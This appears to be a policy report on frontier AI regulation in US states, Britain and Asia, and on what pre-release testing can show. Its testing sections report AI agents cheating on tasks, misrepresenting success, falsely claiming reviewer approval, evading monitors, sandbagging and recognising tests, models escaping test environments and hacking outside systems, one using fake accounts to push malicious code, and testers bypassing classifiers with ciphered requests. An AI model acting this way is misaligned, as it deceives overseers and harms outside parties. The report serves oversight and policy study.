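New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's SB 53, remove the prohibition and greatly reduce the penalties. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

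Illinois adopted its frontier AI law in July 2026, after California and New York. The three laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but only Illinois requires outside audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
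| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for later violations than for the first |
| Other features | State computing centre for researchers and start-ups | Oversight office in the state's financial regulator | Stronger whistleblowing duties, and a ban on local AI rules |

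Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. Developers are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the trend, calling it "reverse federalism", but federal politicians have been trying to replace state laws with a single national rule.

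The Illinois audits could correct SB 53's biggest omission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor could examine test records that none of these people normally see. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. Nobody will know how strict the audits are until 2028 at the earliest.

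### California's first year

By the time SB 53 took effect, the largest developers had frameworks they could use to comply. In December 2025, Anthropic had published one written for the law, and OpenAI relied on its existing Preparedness Framework. Their system cards could serve as transparency reports. Much less is known about what companies have sent to the state, because the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027.

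The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

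OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called its framework ambiguous and said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its framework before the release.

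SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy and explained why before releasing the model. Instead, it explained the condition in the document published with the model, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was clarifying its framework or making an exception for a finished product. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The case also shows that if the state enforces whatever a company promises, the company has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

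SB 53's limits became more obvious after the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI disclosed in July. California said that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, as Pho reported in September. Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. That bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability was more relevant to an escaped model than a duty to publish documents, but it might not have prevented this hack, because a developer has to notice an escape before it can shut the model down.

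California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). California has other laws against deceiving and endangering the public, so the lawsuit alone is not evidence that SB 53 works.

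### Two assessments and a proposal for stricter rules

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey reviews the three state laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The argument about the pace of change is strongest for the choice of tests, which soon go out of date. It is weaker for incident reports, because a duty to report every theft of model weights would not need rewriting each time models improved.

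Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, called SB 53 a critical first step. They found that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed had become serious and documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They wanted California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to deal with first.

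The Carnegie writers know the law well but are close to it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also co-led the writing of the California Report, and Cuéllar worked on both. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI, and one of the writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for better incident reporting carries more weight because it concerns a weakness in an approach that several of them helped design.

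California had already passed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to have an audit. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both and to recommend stronger measures.

The state published those recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to build more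 powerful AI. The recommendations would restore several parts of SB 1047 and go beyond it in places, but they need legislation to become binding.

### Whether the laws change what developers do

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the strictest bills failed, while modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 53 fits this pattern, since most leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as little more than a duty to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

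Supporters reply that it matters whether a promise can be enforced. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that the public can monitor and the state can enforce. A company that drops a safeguard now has to announce the change or risk a penalty, and a new competitor has to publish a framework once it is large enough. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* considers the law's modest requirements an advantage, because disclosure leaves developers free to experiment with different safety methods.

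Both sides could be right about different duties. The law's requirements for frameworks and system cards mostly match existing practice, at least for the companies that already had them. The confidential summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading safety claims are new, but a new duty changes little if companies can meet it with a few vague paragraphs that nobody checks.

The dates of system cards offer a fairly simple test of SB 53's effect. If delays in publishing them, like those at Google and xAI in 2025, disappeared among large developers in 2026 but continued among companies the law doesn't cover, SB 53 would be a likely cause. European rules complicate this comparison less than many other before-and-after comparisons, because the EU's Code requires a report to regulators, not the public, by release day.

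Researchers could also compare successive versions of each framework to see whether companies made their promises vaguer once the state could enforce them. The summary of incident reports due in 2027 will help them check whether companies are reporting incidents. Newsom's office has referred to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the state received only a few reports in the same period, either the law defines incidents too narrowly or companies are not complying.

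None of these comparisons would show whether the law made a model safer. Showing that would require records of company decisions, such as emails showing that managers delayed a release or added a safeguard because they feared breaking their company's own framework. Companies rarely publish such records, but subpoenas and whistleblowers may reveal some.

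## The responses of the United Kingdom and Asian governments, 2023 to 2026

Britain has put more effort into testing frontier models than into legislating for them. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines some of the most powerful models before release, but only with the developers' consent. China requires companies to test and register public AI services before launch, and South Korea has a law with special duties for the largest models. Japan, India and Singapore rely mainly on guidance.

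### Britain's testing institute

Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce on foundation models in spring 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the institute as the first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Its main job is to test new models before and after release. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026.

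At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute could not get access to some models. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

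The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and other crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so a British developer that wants help checking whether its model treats ethnic groups equally has to get it elsewhere.

The institute has a budget of £80 million a year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared this with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centres. Still, the institute's budget allows it to examine only a few models closely.

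### The bill that did not arrive

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on proposals shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In June ministers delayed the AI bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright.

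A month later an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, the minister, Clark (2025), replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This works well for a bank's lending software, because the financial regulator understands loans, but less well for a fault in a foundation model that many industries share.

By October 2026 the UK government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill. As Rough notes, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make some AI safety rules, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

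Pressure grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

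Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan was less open to a law soon afterwards, at Labour's conference. Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the necessary data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

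John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owner, but no British law forbids the training itself. Copyright is also little help against models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain but dropped its training claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place there. Most frontier models that British people use come from the United States and China, so a ban on training them in Britain would make little difference to their safety.

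### A possible route through the cyber bill

The government has moved further on cybersecurity. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help officials learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats. It adds that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. A week earlier, Narayan had said that ministers were considering how companies could report near misses as well as harm.

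*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that the amendment would do much more. In Smith's reading, if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith objected that Parliament had very little time to examine such broad powers.

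If Smith is right, Britain could gain the power to compel testing without passing a frontier AI law. But that power would depend on who uses a model rather than what the model can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered until an essential service relied on it. Later regulations would determine how much testing the government could demand.

### The case for a testing law

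The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, made the most detailed case for legislation in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy. The government has no statutory right of access to models, no power to stop a release and no general duty on developers to report incidents. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has to check developers' safety claims independently. The other gaps concern internal use, evidence of safety before release, open weights, compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers.

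The committee praised UK AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. A developer can decline to share a model, leave an incident unreported, or release a model the institute considers unsafe. The last of these limits the value of testing most, because a test prevents no harm if the developer can ignore a bad result. The committee wanted a combination of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

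On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to a panel of MPs. People must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve good purposes. He suggested that the experts could work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed many of the committee’s own.

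Burnham also quoted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. Burnham intends to seek agreement on his principles in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, but he did not announce a law.

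On 5 December Metreweli called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including those with open weights, before commercial release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

### Why the business secretary rejected compulsory testing

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law the next day in a BBC interview. His main concern was that passing a law might mean Britain had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that much of the race was between the United States and China. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

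Reynolds is right that Britain depends on foreign developers. Losing access to their models could hurt Britain's security as well as its economy, because defenders use them to find flaws in software before attackers do. A British law would also not stop a criminal abroad from attacking a British hospital with a model that its developer never offered in Britain.

There is less evidence that regulation keeps models out. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, that is about four releases in every hundred. Those four could include an important model, and the difference may grow because the Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026. But the British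 figure also shows that avoiding a frontier AI law does not guarantee prompt access.

Officials worry more specifically that creating a regulator could end UK AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin summarises. A company may speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish it. The access was already uncertain in the autumn because the US government had asked to test models before Britain did. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks working with the developers and Washington to keep it. The institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the time.

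The same events also support the other side, because they show that Britain can lose voluntary access even without passing a law. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain could reduce the risk of companies leaving by accepting the safety report they already prepare for the EU, since they would then have little extra work. Britain would gain a right to see the evidence, but not necessarily the hands-on access that makes the institute's own tests useful.

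Reynolds's point about the race between the United States and China is a stronger argument against a law to slow AI development than against a duty to test models before selling them in Britain. China and South Korea have both acted alone, so the claim that no country can do so is too broad.

### What China tests before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

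The process works roughly as follows:

1. The provider checks its training data, tests the model and writes an assessment.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews the documents and can test the model itself.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the provider gets a number and can launch.

Chinese law calls the main procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider cannot lawfully launch the service without it. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 services. A company that builds an app on a model already on the register can use a simpler procedure.

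The Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a technical document from February 2024, explains what providers have to test. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

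| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot simply avoid politics. The pass marks are much more precise than any in the Seoul commitments or the EU's Code of Practice. They are also fairly lenient on ordinary answers, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

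The tests mostly measure what a chatbot tells its users, not what the underlying model can do. The 2024 document advises providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. A model could therefore pass by refusing every question about weapons, even though many leading Chinese models have open weights, which let users remove the refusals.

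### China's wider safety framework and company promises

Chinese officials have since paid more attention to severe risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers flaws that products inherit from open models, and suggests grading risks by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. The framework is guidance, and developers do not have to show that they have followed it before releasing a model.

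Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. They give the government a clearer legal basis for supervision but do not add a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance closely linked to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and study the risks of frontier systems. The commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House but, unlike the Seoul commitments, do not require each company to publish the level of risk at which it would hold back a model.

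### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and sets safety rules. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring have further duties.

The duties for frontier models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. A government decree adds that the model must use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must:

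- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life;
- set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Act does not require the ministry to approve a model before release or the developer to publish its assessment. No Korean model met the threshold when the Act took effect, so these duties mostly concern foreign companies. The larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

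The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties first receives an order to correct the problem and risks a fine if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a small penalty gives a large foreign company little financial reason either to comply or to leave. South Korea's law therefore disproves the claim that one country cannot pass a law, but it is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a strict one.

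### Guidance in Japan, India and Singapore

In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies responsible. It requires companies to cooperate but includes no fines, and it does not require testing before release. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, publishes voluntary guidance for developers on evaluation and red-teaming.

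India briefly took a stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Two weeks later, after start-ups and investors protested, the ministry dropped this advice and asked companies to warn users about unreliable output instead. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws for now, along with voluntary measures and a national database of AI incidents. Binding rules from February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated media, which help people recognise fakes but give no information about the model's other dangers.

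Singapore published a framework for generative AI in May 2024 that covers nine subjects, including testing, security and incident reporting. It suggests that developers disclose basic safety information in a standard form. The government also offers free testing software. In January 2026 it added a framework for AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide when a person must approve its actions. Companies are not required to follow either framework or use the software.

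### What a developer has to do before release

| Country | Required before release | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No general test or report; some developers let UK AISI test their models | UK AISI, by agreement |
| China | Content tests and a filing for most public chatbots | The CAC |
| South Korea | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, above 10^26 operations; no approval needed | The science ministry; users learn that a product uses generative AI |
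| Japan | No test or report | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to disclose |
| India | No test or report | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to disclose |
| Singapore | No test or report; guidance recommends both | Customers and the public, if the developer follows the guidance |

Of these six governments, only China's routinely requires developers to pass a test before a public launch, and the test mainly covers content. UK AISI tests for more severe dangers, but only when developers invite it to. None of the six requires developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, whereas California requires the largest companies to publish summaries. A British hospital choosing between an American model and a Chinese one therefore has to rely largely on what each developer chooses to disclose, or on reports that other governments require.

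## What testing before release can show, 2024 to 2026

Safety frameworks, the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws all depend on evaluations. By late 2026, government institutes and independent researchers had tested many frontier models and learned a good deal about how such tests fail.

### From a feared harm to a test score

Suppose a developer worries that criminals could use its new model to shut down a hospital's computers. It can't test this by attacking a real hospital, so its staff give the model tasks that represent parts of the attack, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving between machines in a simulated network.

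The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step researchers call elicitation. They give it suitable software, improve its instructions, remove the training that makes it refuse, and let it try each task many times. Repeated attempts matter because a criminal who can see whether an attack has worked may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.9^20).

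The developer compares the results with a threshold it set in advance, then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Testers often also compare the model with older ones. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the American institute gave it 40 public cybersecurity exercises. It solved 18, and the best of the other models solved 14. This is fair evidence that o1 was better at such exercises, but not that it would help someone carry out a real cyberattack, such as one on a hospital.

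A low score is hard to interpret. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be 6%, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 about once in 22 tests (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). The testers may also have given it poor instructions.

Developers therefore often have to decide without a clear answer, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. Adding safeguards is sensible when test results are unclear, but the company then also has to show that the safeguards work.

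### Who tests, and on whose terms

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback to the companies. Like UK AISI, it gained no power to stop a release. The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 came in 2026.

Both institutes have also tested safeguards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The testers got past the classifiers in several ways, including by writing requests in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Such tests can give unusually clear results, because one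 working attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness.

Independent evaluators do similar work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies how much models can do on their own and whether companies could keep control of them. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their developers. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before it released the final model. The advice was useful because it came while Anthropic could still change the model, but Anthropic did not have to follow it.

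An outside evaluator depends on the company for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

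Anthropic said evaluators should be experts and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, added that tests should be repeatable. An evaluator who works inside one company, with its private tools, may produce results that nobody else can reproduce.

### A test of four companies' internal models

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", in which agents would run without the company's permission.

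URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the report, lists these results:

- The agents could complete tasks that take people more than two days, about the longest that METR's tests could measure.
- In 16% of their successes on hard tasks, the agents had cheated.
- Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.
- METR also analysed 44 documented incidents in which models were misaligned, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions.

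METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust.

The figure for monitoring is less reassuring than it looks, because testers chose the scenarios, whereas an agent that wanted to avoid detection could wait for one in which the monitor was weak. METR also excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, an agent that deliberately did mediocre work on safety research might do great damage without running anywhere it wasn't authorized to.

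The exercise did have an advantage over a normal pre-release test because it covered models that staff were already relying on, as well as the companies' monitoring. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for judging misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. By then, a misaligned model may already have been writing the company's code for months.

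### What the tests miss

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar?*, based on interviews with people who develop and evaluate foundation models. It concluded that evaluations were useful but could not by themselves establish that a model was safe, partly because developers could game them and because laboratory tests are a poor guide to how a product behaves in use. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.

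Task-based tests can no longer measure improvement once models score close to the maximum. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of this kind for automated AI research by August 2026. The company then has to rely more on staff surveys and judgement, just as it becomes more urgent to know how well models can do this research.

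David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. A team with only a few days of access before a launch would probably miss many of this kind.

After release, users connect a model to new tools and give it jobs that nobody tested. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

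Any realistic number of tests can miss very rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, 10,000 test sessions have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. After release, the model would do it about 1,000 times in 100 million sessions.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass every evaluation of how it tends to behave. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026) raised the concern in March that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's assessment of it. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

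A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour in tests. During a test by UK AISI, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the newer models were better trained or just more aware of being tested. An improvement from training should also appear in ordinary use, while one from awareness might not, so records of real sessions may settle the question better than another test.

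Testers can make a simulation more realistic, but doing so can be risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

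Anthropic found three of the incidents in a quick search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. It found the fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

### The safety case

No single test can settle whether a model is safe, so some researchers want developers to combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that AI companies use them in their own decisions and says that governments could require them.

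A safety-case rule would require a developer to explain why its test results justify releasing the model, whereas a testing rule requires only that it run certain tests. If the argument depends on a filter, for example, the developer needs evidence that the filter works, and has to reconsider the argument if someone defeats it. The argument also covers only the setting it describes, so a case for selling access to a model through an API does not justify publishing its weights.

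Anthropic published an early attempt in October 2025. In Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company concluded that the risk of its models' own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a more elaborate argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. They include:

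- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, the company's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

This structure lets a critic challenge one step at a time, but its wording is imprecise. A reader could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the precautions work. The chance that the model is badly misaligned and the precautions fail is then 2% (0.05 × 0.4). A reader could also reasonably choose 1% and 80%, which gives 0.2%, ten times lower.

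A more basic problem is that several claims can fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests, they may hide both their abilities and their goals, which would make the first two claims wrong. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can verify such arguments yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it and developers can copy methods that work.

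Her objection applies most strongly to loss of control. A claim that a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of dangerous questions is much easier to check. A government could therefore require safety cases for some misuse risks now, and treat safety cases about a model's hidden goals as research reports rather than proof.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but not with its arguments. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

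By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

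The reasons for judging a model safe matter more here than the judgment itself. Good safeguards could still be a valid reason when the next model is released, but limited ability becomes a weaker reason as models improve.

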